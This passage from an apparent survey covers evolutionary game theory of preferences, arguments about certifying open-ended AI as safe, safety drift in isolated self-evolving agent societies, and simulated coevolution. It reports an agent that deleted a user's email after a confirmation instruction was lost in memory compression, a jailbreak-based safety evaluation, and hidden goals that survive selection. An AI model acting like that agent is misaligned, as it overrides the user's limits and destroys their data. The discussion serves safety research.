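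Heifetz and colleagues interpret the extra term as overconfidence rather than a taste for output. The two interpretations are mathematically identical here, because firm 1's goal can also be written as q₁(1 + b₁ − q₁ − q₂). A firm that wants only profit, but thinks customers will pay b₁ more than they actually will, makes the same choices as a firm that likes output. No one could tell from this market's sales records whether the firms' goals or their beliefs had changed. To find out, someone would have to convince a firm of the true price and see whether it cut its output.

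### How general the result is

Heifetz and colleagues prove that distorted preferences have an advantage in almost every game of a broad class. Let Π₁(x₁, x₂) be player 1's material payoff when the players take actions x₁ and x₂. Player 1 maximises Π₁ plus some distortion of strength τ, which could represent altruism, spite or concern for status, and which disappears when τ = 0. Player 2 has no distortion. As τ increases from zero, the equilibrium actions shift, and player 1's material payoff changes at the rate

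(∂Π₁/∂x₁)(dx₁/dτ) + (∂Π₁/∂x₂)(dx₂/dτ)

The left-hand term is the effect of player 1's own change in behaviour. It is zero because player 1 was already choosing the best action at the original equilibrium, and when payoffs vary smoothly, a small move away from the best action barely lowers the payoff. The right-hand term is the effect of player 2's reaction, which is generally not zero. In the duopoly, a taste for output of 0.02 would cost firm 1 about 0.0001 if its rival did not react. With the reaction, firm 1 gains about 0.002.

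A little of the distortion helps if the rate is positive, and a little of its opposite helps if the rate is negative, so one game might reward altruism and another spite. Either way, once pure payoff-maximisers had almost taken over, some other type would earn more, so the population can't converge to pure payoff-maximisers. This holds for every selection process in the model that makes types with higher average payoffs grow faster. The journal version of *What to maximize if you must* (2007) makes the same claim for "almost every family of distortions".

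"Almost every" is used here in the technical sense that the exceptions are negligible among all smooth games and distortions, much as single points are negligible on a line. The exceptions might still be common in life, and they include any situation where the agents don't affect each other. The theorem also doesn't imply that the surviving distortion is large, so a practical forecast requires working out its size for the particular game. In the duopoly example of Heifetz and colleagues, cutting the interaction between the players to a tenth of its strength shrinks the stable bias from 0.2 to about 0.002.

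The proof also needs actions that can vary continuously. If an agent has only two moves and strictly prefers one, a slight distortion usually leaves its choice unchanged, so it earns the same as an undistorted agent. Larger distortions can still matter in such games. Heifetz and colleagues cite earlier work showing that pure payoff-maximisers are not viable in the prisoner's dilemma when players can see each other's preferences. The theory usually makes no prediction for indefinitely repeated games, because they have so many equilibria that it is unclear which one a small distortion would lead to.

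### What opponents must be able to see

The profit-seeker cut its output to 0.25 because it knew what kind of firm it was facing. If it can't tell, and almost all firms are profit-seekers, it will produce a third whoever its rival is. A mutant with b = 0.25 will produce about 0.46 and earn 0.095, less than the 0.111 that everyone else earns, so it will die out.

Heifetz and colleagues also solve the duopoly for the case where firms see each other's preferences in a share r of their meetings and know nothing about them in the rest. The taste for output then settles at 2r/(9 + r). That is 0.2 when preferences are always visible, 0.105 when they are visible half the time, 0.022 when they are visible in one meeting in ten, and zero only when they are never visible. Distortions also survive if players always receive a noisy signal of each other's preferences, as long as the error has a fixed maximum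 size.

Agents might do even better by looking committed without being so. Heifetz and colleagues let players misrepresent their taste, but reduced their payoff by c times the square of the exaggeration. With c = 1, their formulas give a true taste for output of 0.163 and a displayed taste of 0.204. With c = 0.1, the true taste falls to 0.062 and the displayed taste rises to 0.215. If lying carries no penalty, rivals ignore the signals and players again behave like pure profit-seekers. Faking commitment must therefore carry a penalty for the display to influence rivals. The economist Robert Frank gave blushing as an example. Someone who could suppress such automatic reactions would lie more successfully, but might also react more slowly to danger.

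Heifetz and colleagues note that players who meet repeatedly can reach the same equilibrium without reading each other's preferences directly, by adapting to what they see each other do. This can happen even if they know very little about each other.

In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied finite games between randomly matched players whose preferences are entirely hidden from each other. According to Alger and Weibull's summary in an early version of *Homo Moralis* (2012), any stable population plays a symmetric Nash equilibrium of the material game, one in which both players use the same strategy. The agents therefore behave as if they wanted only material payoff. Selection can also sustain every symmetric equilibrium that is strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone does worse.

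Firms that behave like profit-seekers need not want profit. Alger and Weibull point out that when the range of possible preferences is wide enough, no single preference is strictly stable, because some other preference always leads to the same behaviour and earns the same. Imagine a firm that likes producing exactly a third. Among profit-seekers it earns 0.111, as they do, so selection favours neither kind and the number of such firms can drift by chance. Now suppose demand drops, and the price becomes 0.8 minus total output instead of 1 minus total output. Two profit-seekers would each cut production to 0.267 and earn 0.071, while two firms that still produced a third would earn 0.044 each. Before demand changed, nobody could have told the two kinds of firm apart by their sales. Hidden preferences therefore make behaviour easier to predict under familiar conditions, but they do not stop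 goals from drifting.

Dekel and colleagues also found that a strict equilibrium can be unstable even if players rarely observe an opponent's preferences, provided those observations are completely reliable. In a prisoner's dilemma where everyone defects, for example, mutants who cooperate only when they recognise each other would lose nothing in other meetings and gain whenever recognition occurs. By contrast, Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that all strict equilibria remain stable if the signal about an opponent's preferences is almost uninformative, no matter how often players receive it.

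Mimics of this kind could also destabilise the duopoly's end point. Mutants could behave like ordinary firms with b = 0.2 except when they recognised each other, in which case they would produce 0.25 each and earn 0.125. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that such mutants can invade any population with inefficient strategies, which undermines the claim that selection can preserve inefficient preferences. But the mimics follow more complicated rules than agents who just maximise a fixed goal. If those rules are hard to learn or carry out, the simpler agents may survive.

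### Assortative matching and partly moral preferences

The models so far assume that partners meet at random. In many populations agents mostly meet others like themselves, because they interact with relatives, neighbours or people who share their religion. Alger and Weibull measure this with an index σ, the chance that a very rare mutant meets another mutant of the same kind. It is 0 under random matching and 1 if each type meets only its own. It is positive whenever two partners may have inherited their preferences from the same source, such as a parent or a teacher.

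Let π(x, y) be the material payoff from playing x against y. If the residents play y and a rare mutant type plays x, the mutants earn on average

(1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x)

If the residents want to maximise this expression, their behaviour in equilibrium with each other is already what would be best for a mutant. A mutant can therefore at most match them. This holds even if agents cannot observe each other's preferences.

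Alger and Weibull call an agent *homo moralis* if it maximises (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x). Here π(x, y) is the agent's own payoff, and π(x, x) is what it would earn if its partner did the same as it does. The second term resembles Kant's test of whether one could want everyone to follow the same rule. The main theorem in both the early version and the published paper (Alger and Weibull, 2013) is that the stable degree of morality κ equals σ. Types that behave differently are unstable, given some technical conditions.

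In the duopoly with hidden preferences, such firms each produce 1/(3 + σ). Under random matching, each produces 1/3 and earns a profit of 0.111. At σ = 0.5, output falls to 0.286 and profit rises to 0.122. At σ = 1, each firm earns 0.125, the most that two equal firms can. Selection has again moved the firms away from pure profit-seeking, but this time their profits rise. However, their morality extends only to each other. At σ = 0.5 customers pay 0.43 instead of 0.33, so for them the result is much like a cartel.

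More assortment does not always change behaviour. One of Alger and Weibull's examples is a prisoner's dilemma that pays 5 each for mutual cooperation and 3 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator gets 2. Under their formula, agents never cooperate unless κ exceeds a quarter. Above that, the probability of cooperating rises with κ and reaches one at two thirds. If σ is 0.2, the corresponding moral agents, whose κ is also 0.2, defect as selfish ones do, so selection cannot favour one type over the other.

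It is less clear that selection favours this kind of morality over ordinary altruism, in which an agent puts some weight on its partner's actual payoff. In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) found a loophole in the definition of stability: a type counts as stable if it out-earns mutants in every equilibrium, so it passes automatically when there are no equilibria. This happens to *homo moralis* in one of their examples, where two players contribute to a shared good. They tried to close the loophole with two ways of letting players randomise. The first allows altruists to invade wherever the two types behave differently. Under the second, every equilibrium between moral agents is also an equilibrium between altruists, so the difference in behaviour almost disappears. *Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (2020), by the same researchers, had already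 given a counterexample to the main theorem, with a repair.

Moral and altruistic firms can be hard to tell apart in the duopoly. A firm that maximises its own profit plus σ times its rival's produces 1/(3 + σ) against a copy of itself, just as the moral firm does. Their outputs differ against an aggressive rival that produces 0.5. With σ = 0.5, the moral firm then produces 0.25 and the altruist only 0.125. The evidence therefore supports assortment more strongly as an explanation of why agents might come to restrain themselves than of what they would want.

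### End points, speed and path

All these results describe the preferences at which selection can stop changing agents. They assume that agents reach an equilibrium given their current preferences, and that selection then acts on the payoffs from that equilibrium. This is reasonable for the duopoly, which is a potential game, so firms that adjust their output one at a time will reach an equilibrium. Learners in rock-paper-scissors may never reach one, and the payoffs that selection acts on may then differ from those the theory uses.

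The theory also leaves the speed of selection largely open. Heifetz and colleagues allow any rule by which higher earners grow faster, and different rules can give very different timescales. Suppose firms leave copies in proportion to their profits, and one firm in a thousand is a mutant while the rest are pure profit-seekers. Mutants with b = 0.25 would make up half the population after about 60 generations, and mutants with b = 0.02 after about 360. If growth were a tenth as sensitive to profit, both would take roughly ten times as long.

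The path depends on which mutants appear. If preferences change only in tiny steps, the taste for output rises gradually from 0 towards 0.2. If large changes are possible, b = 0.25 may take over first, and lower values then replace it. Simulations in which goals evolve can track such paths, but only for the mutation and copying rules their designers choose.

Selection can also act only on the preferences that exist. The end point of 0.2 applies to firms that want profit plus a fixed multiple of output, and other kinds of firm might displace them. Heifetz and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that researchers in earlier studies tailored the preferences to the game. Their general theorem addresses this by covering almost every distortion. It rules out convergence to pure payoff-maximisers but, because it is so general, doesn't identify what replaces them.

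When the game and the range of possible preferences are known, the theory suggests ways to influence the outcome. Heifetz and colleagues point out that institutions such as markets and auctions may shape the long-run preferences of their participants. In the duopoly, hiding the firms' preferences from each other in half of their meetings would roughly halve the stable taste for output. Hiding them in every meeting would restore profit-seeking behaviour, as long as firms were still paired at random.

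## Theory: can an open-ended system be certified safe in advance?

Certifying a system in advance means showing, before it runs, that nothing it later does will exceed an agreed level of harm. Economists can forecast how selection will change the two firms in the duopoly because they know the game and the full range of preferences. Nobody can list the possibilities for an open-ended system in this way, because it keeps producing things its observers have not thought of. According to three published arguments, certification must therefore either fail or require giving something up. The boldest, a claimed proof of impossibility, depends most on added assumptions.

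### Control against creativity

In an ordinary search, a designer writes down a measure of the desired result, such as a classifier's accuracy, and a program maximises it. In an open-ended search, the designer sets only the incentives and the surroundings. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) compare this role to regulating an economy. They distinguish the designer's ideal objective, which includes doing no harm, from the explicit incentives that drive the search, such as survival and reproduction. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents also have incentives of their own. These can differ from the incentives that drive the search, as in the duopoly, where selection for profit produced firms that pursued output.

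Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- Designers influence the products of an open-ended search only indirectly.
- Small changes in the starting conditions can have large effects that nobody foresees, because the process involves coevolution, chaos and accidents of history.
- Restrictions tight enough to exclude harmful products also exclude some of the discoveries that make the search worthwhile.
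- Designers must therefore give up some control or some creativity.

The chaotic learners in rock-paper-scissors support the claim about small changes but also show its limits. Nobody could forecast their path, yet it stayed within firm bounds as long as learning was continuous. Ecoffet and colleagues likewise acknowledge that open-ended searches may have large-scale regularities that designers could exploit. They suggest running a search for a while, copying it, continuing the copies with different random seeds and measuring how far they diverge.

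Biology offers mixed evidence. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in for, and an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". Fox breeders choose the parents in every generation, whereas nobody could recall the toads. The foxes therefore show that people can steer an evolving population as it changes, which is much easier than predicting where it will go.

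How much a restriction limits creativity depends on the task. Cutting off network access would not hinder a search for chess openings, but it would severely hinder a search for new ways to run an online business. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a simple benchmark for measuring this loss, in which a program must discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

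Sheth and colleagues make the stronger claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily worsens the third, but they do not derive it. Their example is OpenClaw's public registry of add-on skills, which reportedly passed 5,400 entries within 60 days of launch, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. The example shows rapid growth with poor security, but it doesn't show that better security would have required less novelty.

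Keeping agents' goals tied to the explicit incentives would not guarantee safety either. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that much of what people value, including love and justice, comes from humans pursuing more than reproduction.

### Why a safety judgement may not carry over

The argument of Sheth and colleagues is about time. Let h(A) be the harm that an artefact A would do, and let Mₜ be what an observer knows after seeing all artefacts up to time t. The observer's estimate of the risk is

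Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

An artefact counts as acceptably safe if this estimate is no higher than some threshold ε. Certification fails if there are later times u and v, with t < u < v, such that

Rₜ(Aᵤ) ≤ ε and Rₜ(Aᵥ) > ε

One artefact passes the test but a later one does not. The argument is that a certificate issued at time t depends on what observers know at that time, and a system that keeps producing novelty will always go on to produce artefacts that those observers predict less well. Approval at time t therefore does not guarantee that later artefacts are safe.

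The formula defines a failure without proving that any particular system will fail. It also uses the observer's knowledge at time t to rate both artefacts, so, taken literally, the observer can already tell that the later one is too risky. The more worrying case is one where the observer approves the later artefact too, and finds out the truth only when it arrives:

Rₜ(Aᵥ) ≤ ε but Rᵥ(Aᵥ) > ε

An open-ended system can also produce unpredictable content without producing unpredictable harm. For example, a system could compose piano music in ever-changing styles that listeners can learn to follow but could not have foreseen. It would meet the definition of open-endedness, but h would be close to zero for every piece, so a certificate issued on the first day would stay valid. AlphaGo is a real example, since even its strangest moves only placed stones on a board. Similarly, Sheth and colleagues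 give a parallel condition for alignment with human values and concede that it cannot be derived from novelty and learnability alone.

The argument supports a conclusion about harm only if we also assume that the system can produce harmful artefacts and that observers will not recognise them in time. Both assumptions are plausible for a system that does biological research or an agent that can spend money, so the argument is a good reason not to extrapolate from tests in such cases. If inspectors check 3,000 randomly chosen artefacts and find nothing harmful, they can normally be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the rest are harmful. But that calculation assumes that the rest come from the same distribution, and a system that keeps producing novelty violates that assumption.

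Developers could instead certify a limit on the system. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) treats safety as a property of the process that updates a robot, and requires every update to keep the robot within an admissible region. A robot that starts inside the region will then stay there whatever it learns. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a related approach that restricts what a search may try. A robot arm whose motor cannot exceed a certain force is safe in that respect even if nobody can predict how it will move.

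This works only if someone can define the region and check it. A limit on force is easy to check, but a rule against misleading users probably requires a trained model as the judge. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists two open problems that apply here. The first is preserving safety when updates combine, and the second is evaluating safety when the judge changes along with the system. As an example of the first, one update might let an assistant read customer records and another might let it post online. A check that looks at each update separately could approve both, even though together they would let the assistant post those records online.

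An artefact can also become dangerous without changing. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, note that the same text may be harmless as passing context, unsafe as a lasting memory and critical once an agent turns it into a rule for its workflow. The formula above misses this because h depends only on the artefact, not on how the agent uses it. Chen and colleagues propose checking safety whenever the agent changes its stored state, and again when it uses the result.

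Losing information can have the same effect. Sheth and colleagues relay a report of an OpenClaw agent whose user had told it to ask for confirmation before acting. The software discarded that instruction when it compressed the agent's memory, and the agent began deleting the user's email. Deleting email is not a novel behaviour, but a safety assessment made while the instruction was in memory would have been out of date once it was lost.

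### Guidance in place of a certificate

Hughes and colleagues argue that people can guide open-ended systems, and that any system worth building must allow this. By their definition, a system stops being open-ended for people once its artefacts become too complex for them to follow. They suggest designing systems that teach people about what the systems discover, let people choose directions and alert them to surprising artefacts. Because some dangers cannot be foreseen, they also want safety measures that improve in response to new problems. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to direct such a system effectively towards an objective while keeping it open-ended.

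Learnability offers less protection than this suggests. People's predictions may improve only slightly or too late. Someone who has studied a hundred computer viruses can better predict the next one, but that knowledge came too late to stop the first hundred. The definition also doesn't guarantee that a system will remain learnable. If people can no longer follow its artefacts, the system no longer counts as open-ended, but it keeps running. The argument does support continuous supervision by people who keep learning, provided that the system is paused until they catch up or that they can undo the damage.

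### The claimed impossibility of a safe, isolated society

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, claim that no society of AI agents can evolve continuously, be completely isolated and remain safe. While Sheth and colleagues worry about new behaviour, this argument is about agents forgetting the safe behaviour they started with. It has four steps:

- A standard π* gives the probability that each possible text should have under human safety norms. Nearly all of its weight falls on a set of safe texts.
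- The agents are isolated. In each round they generate N texts, possibly filter them, and then adjust their weights to fit those texts alone.
- Information about π* can never increase under these conditions.
- Rare safe behaviour goes missing from the samples and then fades from the agents, so the system moves away from π*.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the system's output distribution Pₜ is from the standard π*. It is the sum over all texts z of π*(z) log[π*(z)/Pₜ(z)], which is zero if the two distributions match and large if the system rarely produces texts that are likely under π*.

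Isolation gives the process the form of a Markov chain, in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it:

π* → Θ₀ → D₁ → Θ₁ → D₂ → Θ₂ → …

Here Θₜ stands for the weights of all the agents after round t, and Dₜ for the texts they learn from in that round. Human norms shaped the initial weights, but from then on the agents can consult only their current selves, like scribes who copy from the latest copy because the original has burned. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then says that

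I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. (For this to mean anything, the standard must be uncertain from the outset, because mutual information with a fixed quantity is always zero.)

This step is valid, but it allows the information to stay constant. Suppose the standard is equally likely to be either of two rules, so knowing which one it is provides one bit of information. If the agents copy the rule perfectly, they keep the whole bit forever. If each round has a 1% chance of swapping the rule for the other one, about 0.35 bits remain after 20 rounds. The loss depends on how accurately the agents copy, which the inequality does not specify.

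An agent can also know a standard perfectly and still break it, and its behaviour can become safer without any new information. Suppose 90 of every 100 texts are safe, and the agents use what they already know to discard half of the unsafe ones and none of the safe ones. That leaves 90 safe texts and 5 unsafe ones, so the agents now learn from data that are 94.7% safe. Wang and colleagues' model permits this kind of filter, so any proof of decline must come from the sampling step.

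### What finite samples can and cannot show

Taking more samples makes it less likely that a given behaviour is missed, but rarer behaviours can still be missed. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that it is missing from N independent samples is (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the chance is 37%. With 10,000 samples it drops to about 1 in 22,000, but a behaviour ten times rarer would still be missing 37% of the time.

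A behaviour that is missing from the training data does not necessarily disappear from the model, because language models generalise. Practice in refusing to help with burglary may keep a model refusing to help with arson. Wang and colleagues rule this out with an assumption. If no sample falls in or near a set A of safe behaviours, then on average

new P(A) ≤ (1 − η) × old P(A) + r

where η is between 0 and 1 and r is a remainder that depends on the sample size. This is a claim about how models learn, and it does not follow from isolation.

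Even with this assumption, safety need not decline on average, because the assumption covers only the rounds in which the behaviour is missing. For example, if a learner reproduces the frequencies in its sample exactly, a behaviour with probability 0.001 disappears for good in 37% of cases, but in 26% it appears at least twice, so its probability at least doubles. The losses and gains cancel, and the average probability stays at 0.001.

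The same is true of safe behaviour as a whole. If 90% of this learner's output is safe at the start, the average over many runs stays at 90%. In any single run, chance eventually makes the output either entirely safe, with 90% probability, or entirely unsafe, with 10% probability. With 1,000 samples per round, this takes about 650 rounds on average. The process is the same as genetic drift, with texts in place of genes, and it removes rare dangerous behaviour as readily as rare safe behaviour.

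The theorem also applies only to systems that have already departed badly from the standard. It assumes that the standard gives A a probability of at least δ, while the system gives A and its neighbourhood at most c/N, for some constant c. For example, with δ = 0.05, c = 1 and N = 1,000, the system produces the behaviour at most a fiftieth as often as it should. The proof does not show that a system which starts close to the standard must drift this far. The formal conclusion is that isolated evolution "typically" degrades safety, which is much weaker than the "impossible" in the abstract.

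The measure of safety is also flawed, because proving that a system's divergence from π* grows would not show that the system becomes more harmful. A system that answers every message with the same polite refusal would do little harm, but its divergence from π* would be infinite because it never produces the other texts that the standard calls for.

Finally, the argument requires complete isolation. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the same inequality to groups of language models that reason together, and shows that a new input with direct access to the evidence can increase the information they hold. By the same logic, even occasional human corrections would break the chain that Wang and colleagues rely on, though a few corrections might not keep the agents safe. One remedy Wang and colleagues suggest is to roll the agents back to an earlier safe version, which brings in no new information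 from outside. If this works, an isolated system can stay near its starting level of safety by giving up some of what it has learned.

### The laboratory test

Wang and colleagues also built two isolated systems on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and ran each for 20 rounds. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning, which changed their weights. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory.

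The researchers tested the agents from every round on 50 harmful requests, using an automated attack designed to defeat refusals. They rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and tested truthfulness with 817 questions on subjects such as health and law. In the system that updated its weights, the harmfulness score rose from 3.6 to 4.1, attacks succeeded more often and truthfulness fell. In the memory system, resistance to attack declined more slowly, but truthfulness fell faster.

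Both systems got worse, as the theory predicts, but they were not robustly safe to begin with. A starting score of 3.6 out of 5 means that the agents were already giving quite harmful answers under attack. Both systems were also isolated, so without a third that had the same training plus outside correction, we can't attribute the decline to isolation.

Other causes are plausible. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe even when they learned from harmless tasks, over as many as 800 steps, and identifies experience of carrying out tasks as a key driver. Such agents may be learning to act where they should refuse, which is different from losing rare behaviour by chance. Varying the number of samples per round would help separate the two explanations. If the decline happens because rare behaviour is missing from the samples, larger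 samples should slow it, whereas a learned habit of acting could persist or even grow stronger.

Selection among updates could also erode safety. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps whatever works locally may retain updates whose safety assumptions do not hold elsewhere. They call this a possible mechanism of drift and do not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* describes maintaining safety through sustained self-improvement as an open problem. According to the impossibility argument, an isolated system that loses information about human norms can regain it only by luck. Anyone who builds such a system therefore has to explain what will preserve that information, such as a copy of the original model that later training cannot alter.

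## Simulated evolution: populations whose goals and strategies evolve

Simulated evolution lets researchers run a population for thousands of generations, keep a complete record and restart from the same point. In most of these simulations, only strategies evolve, under a fixed rule for who survives. In a few, agents also inherit goals, which can change from parent to offspring.

### How coevolving strategies fail to improve

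In 2001 Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack reduced coevolution to contests between numbers. In the simplest version each individual is a single number, the higher number wins, and individuals that beat more members of a rival population leave more copies. An observer can see directly whether the numbers are rising, whereas most games have no such absolute measure of skill.

Suppose two populations of 100-bit strings compete, the string with more ones wins each contest, and mutation flips a random bit. If the strings in one population have between 70 and 80 ones and those in the other have between 40 and 50, every member of the first population wins all its contests and every member of the second loses all of them. Everyone within a population then has the same score, so selection cannot favour one member over another. Researchers call this loss of gradient, or disengagement. Mutation continues,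 and in a string with 75 ones, three flips in four remove a one, so the leading population gets worse while it still wins every contest.

Cycling can also make a population worse. Suppose each individual has two numbers, and two individuals compete on whichever number they are closer on, with the higher value winning. Let the individuals be A = (5, 7), B = (2, 8) and C = (3, 4). B beats A on the second number, 8 to 7, and C beats B on the first, 3 to 2. If B replaces A and C then replaces B, each winner has replaced the individual it beat, but C is lower than A on both numbers. A also beats C, so the sequence can start again, as in rock-paper-scissors.

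Populations can also stop improving while everyone scores well, an outcome Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack called a mediocre stable state in 1998. For example, one population might write problems for another to solve. If the writers are rewarded when the solvers succeed, both score best with trivial problems, and selection doesn't favor change in either. If the writers are instead rewarded when the solvers fail, they could evolve to write impossible problems. All the solvers would then score equally badly, so selection couldn't favor the better ones.

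### Testing against earlier generations

Current scores can't distinguish these outcomes from progress. In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who simulated pursuers and evaders, proposed testing current individuals against their opponents' ancestors. Suppose a pursuer from generation 400 catches half of the evaders it meets in its own generation. Its results against stored evaders could follow any of these patterns:

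| | Generation 100 | Generation 200 | Generation 300 | Generation 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting improvement | 95% | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| Cycling | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| No useful change | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A poor result against an old opponent does not always mean that evolution has failed. If current opponents no longer use a certain trick, keeping a defence against it may be wasteful. The test is also limited because all the stored opponents come from one history. A pursuer could beat every evader its own lineage met and still fail against evaders from another simulation.

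Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, addressed this with outside opponents. They used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and take turns executing one instruction each. Because the memory holds both code and data, a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions and make it crash. The last warrior running wins.

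The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them. In each round, the program evolved a new warrior against the champions of earlier rounds, which stayed unchanged. The goal in every round was to survive for as long as possible while eliminating the other warriors.

Kumar and colleagues evolved one warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% on average, so most had learned to exploit a particular opponent. When evolution continued over many rounds against past champions, the new warriors did better and better against the human-written ones. This is stronger evidence of improvement than wins over their own ancestors would be.

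Rock-paper-scissors cycles among the warriors were 77% less common when each warrior had to face the last ten champions instead of only the latest.

### Did separate runs converge?

The 96 multi-round runs began with different human warriors, so Kumar and colleagues could test whether evolution leads to similar results from different starting points. They described each evolved warrior's behaviour by its scores against 317 human warriors, and its code by a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content. Over the rounds, behaviour became more similar across runs, but code did not.

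The convergence in behaviour was weak. It appeared only in statistics over many runs, and if the trend continued, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Some of it may result from the measure, because warriors that beat nearly everyone necessarily have similar scores. Every run also used the same language model with similar instructions, so a bias in the model could have contributed alongside selection. The code did not converge, which suggests that the model was not simply writing the same program each time, but this comparison relied on embeddings, which describe programs only crudely.

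Each run also settled down over time, but this is partly due to the design. After ten rounds, the newest champion is only one of ten opponents, so each round changes the conditions less than the one before. Two populations that both kept adapting would not have this stabilising influence.

The results still suggest that how well a warrior will perform may be easier to predict than how its code will work. In a separate test, a simple statistical model given only embeddings of the code explained about 46% of the variation in how many human-written warriors a program could beat or tie. That is useful, given that small edits to a warrior can reverse the result of a battle.

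Unlike Core War, whose designers decided what counts as winning, Tierra had no contest to win. In this artificial world, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, programs copied themselves in a shared memory and competed for processor time. Ray started with a program of 80 instructions. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying and ran their neighbours' copying code instead. Tierra had no rule about parasitism, and a parasite alone in the memory could not reproduce, so anyone who tested it in isolation would have judged it a failure.

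### Inherited goals and shielding

Tierra's programs copy themselves, but no part of them represents a goal that could change separately from their behaviour. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, made that separation possible. They placed agents in an artificial world and asked whether the agents could learn when natural selection was the only feedback from outside. Each agent inherited two neural networks:

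- The action network chose what to do. Its starting weights were inherited, and learning changed them during the agent's life.
- The evaluation network rated the agent's situation as better or worse. It stayed fixed for life and supplied the signal for learning, so an agent became more likely to repeat actions that improved the rating.

The evaluation network therefore defined the agent's goal, in the sense of what the agent was trained to pursue. Selection favoured survival and reproduction, but behaviour that earned a high rating did not necessarily help with either; for example, an agent whose network gave starvation a high rating would learn to starve.

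Ackley and Littman found that populations that both learned and evolved were more successful at surviving to the end of the simulation than populations that did only one. They then ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit. It lasted a long time before dying out, and they linked its long survival and its extinction to different effects.

The helpful effect was the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that agents first have to learn becomes inborn over generations. Learning takes time, and an agent can die before it finishes. Agents born with roughly the right behaviour therefore have an advantage, and selection builds that behaviour into the inherited action network.

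That success can lead to shielding, the harmful effect. Suppose early generations learn to avoid dangerous predators because their evaluation networks rate predators as bad, and later generations avoid them from birth. An agent that inherits the opposite rating now avoids predators anyway, at least at first, so selection no longer removes the wrong goal.

Suppose one birth in a thousand reverses the rating, either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a wrong rating reduces an agent's offspring by a tenth, about 1% of the population will have it at any time. If good instincts eliminate that loss, the share rises to about 43% on average after 1,000 generations and continues towards half.

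The instincts may not protect the population forever. Agents keep learning throughout their lives, so one that rates predators as good can slowly unlearn its inborn caution. A mutation that damages the instinct also becomes more dangerous, because learning would no longer correct the damage. Learning can also mask poor instincts. If it reliably corrects them, selection does little to improve them.

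Ordinary behaviour does not reveal a shielded goal, just as sales records did not reveal which firms wanted something other than profit. The extinction in Ackley and Littman's study happened in one population, so it shows that shielding can occur but not how often it would destroy other populations.

### Rewards that change with experience

An evaluation network that changes only by mutation adapts slowly. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) describes a quicker method, tested on simulated creatures called Ents. Ent mothers adjust the rewards they pass on according to their own experience.

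Ents live for up to about 200 seconds of simulated time in a small 3D world. They eat plants, and can reproduce when they touch each other. They also collect coins, which have no use. Each Ent receives the reward

θ₁ × food eaten + θ₂ × offspring + θ₃ × coins gained + other terms

The coefficients start at 0.3 for food, 1 for offspring and 0.3 for each coin. The other terms cover pain, which includes a penalty of 1 for dying early, and three more things that Ents can exchange. The pain coefficient is fixed, so it gives the others a constant reference point.

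Every Ent inherits its mother's coefficients, along with expectations of how much reward of each type an Ent should have collected by a given age. When an Ent becomes a mother, the program compares her totals with those expectations. If she has received more coin reward than expected, her offspring inherits a slightly higher coin coefficient and a higher expectation. If she has received less, both go down. The size of these changes doesn't depend on how far her total was from the expectation.

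This rule alone would not make Ents give up coins, because a mother who collects many coins passes on a stronger reward for collecting them. Reproduction corrects this. Ents that spend too long on coins tend to have fewer offspring, so they contribute fewer of the adjustments. Bailey compares the overall process to a majority vote.

All Ents also share one policy, which learns from everyone's rewards, so an Ent's coefficients influence behaviour mainly by contributing to what the whole population learns. Ackley and Littman's agents, by contrast, each had their own networks.

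The main experiment tested whether a population could abandon something it had been rewarded for. With fixed rewards and no learning, Ents coped with up to 30 new coins every ten seconds. At 50 or more they always died out, because they spent their time collecting coins instead of eating and reproducing. Bailey then raised the supply steadily from 10 coins to either 107 or 150 over 10,000 seconds. The table shows how many populations survived.

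| Condition | Slower rise | Faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| Neither learning nor evolution | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Evolution of bodies only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning with fixed rewards | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning and evolution with fixed rewards | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning with changing rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Learning and evolution with changing rewards | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

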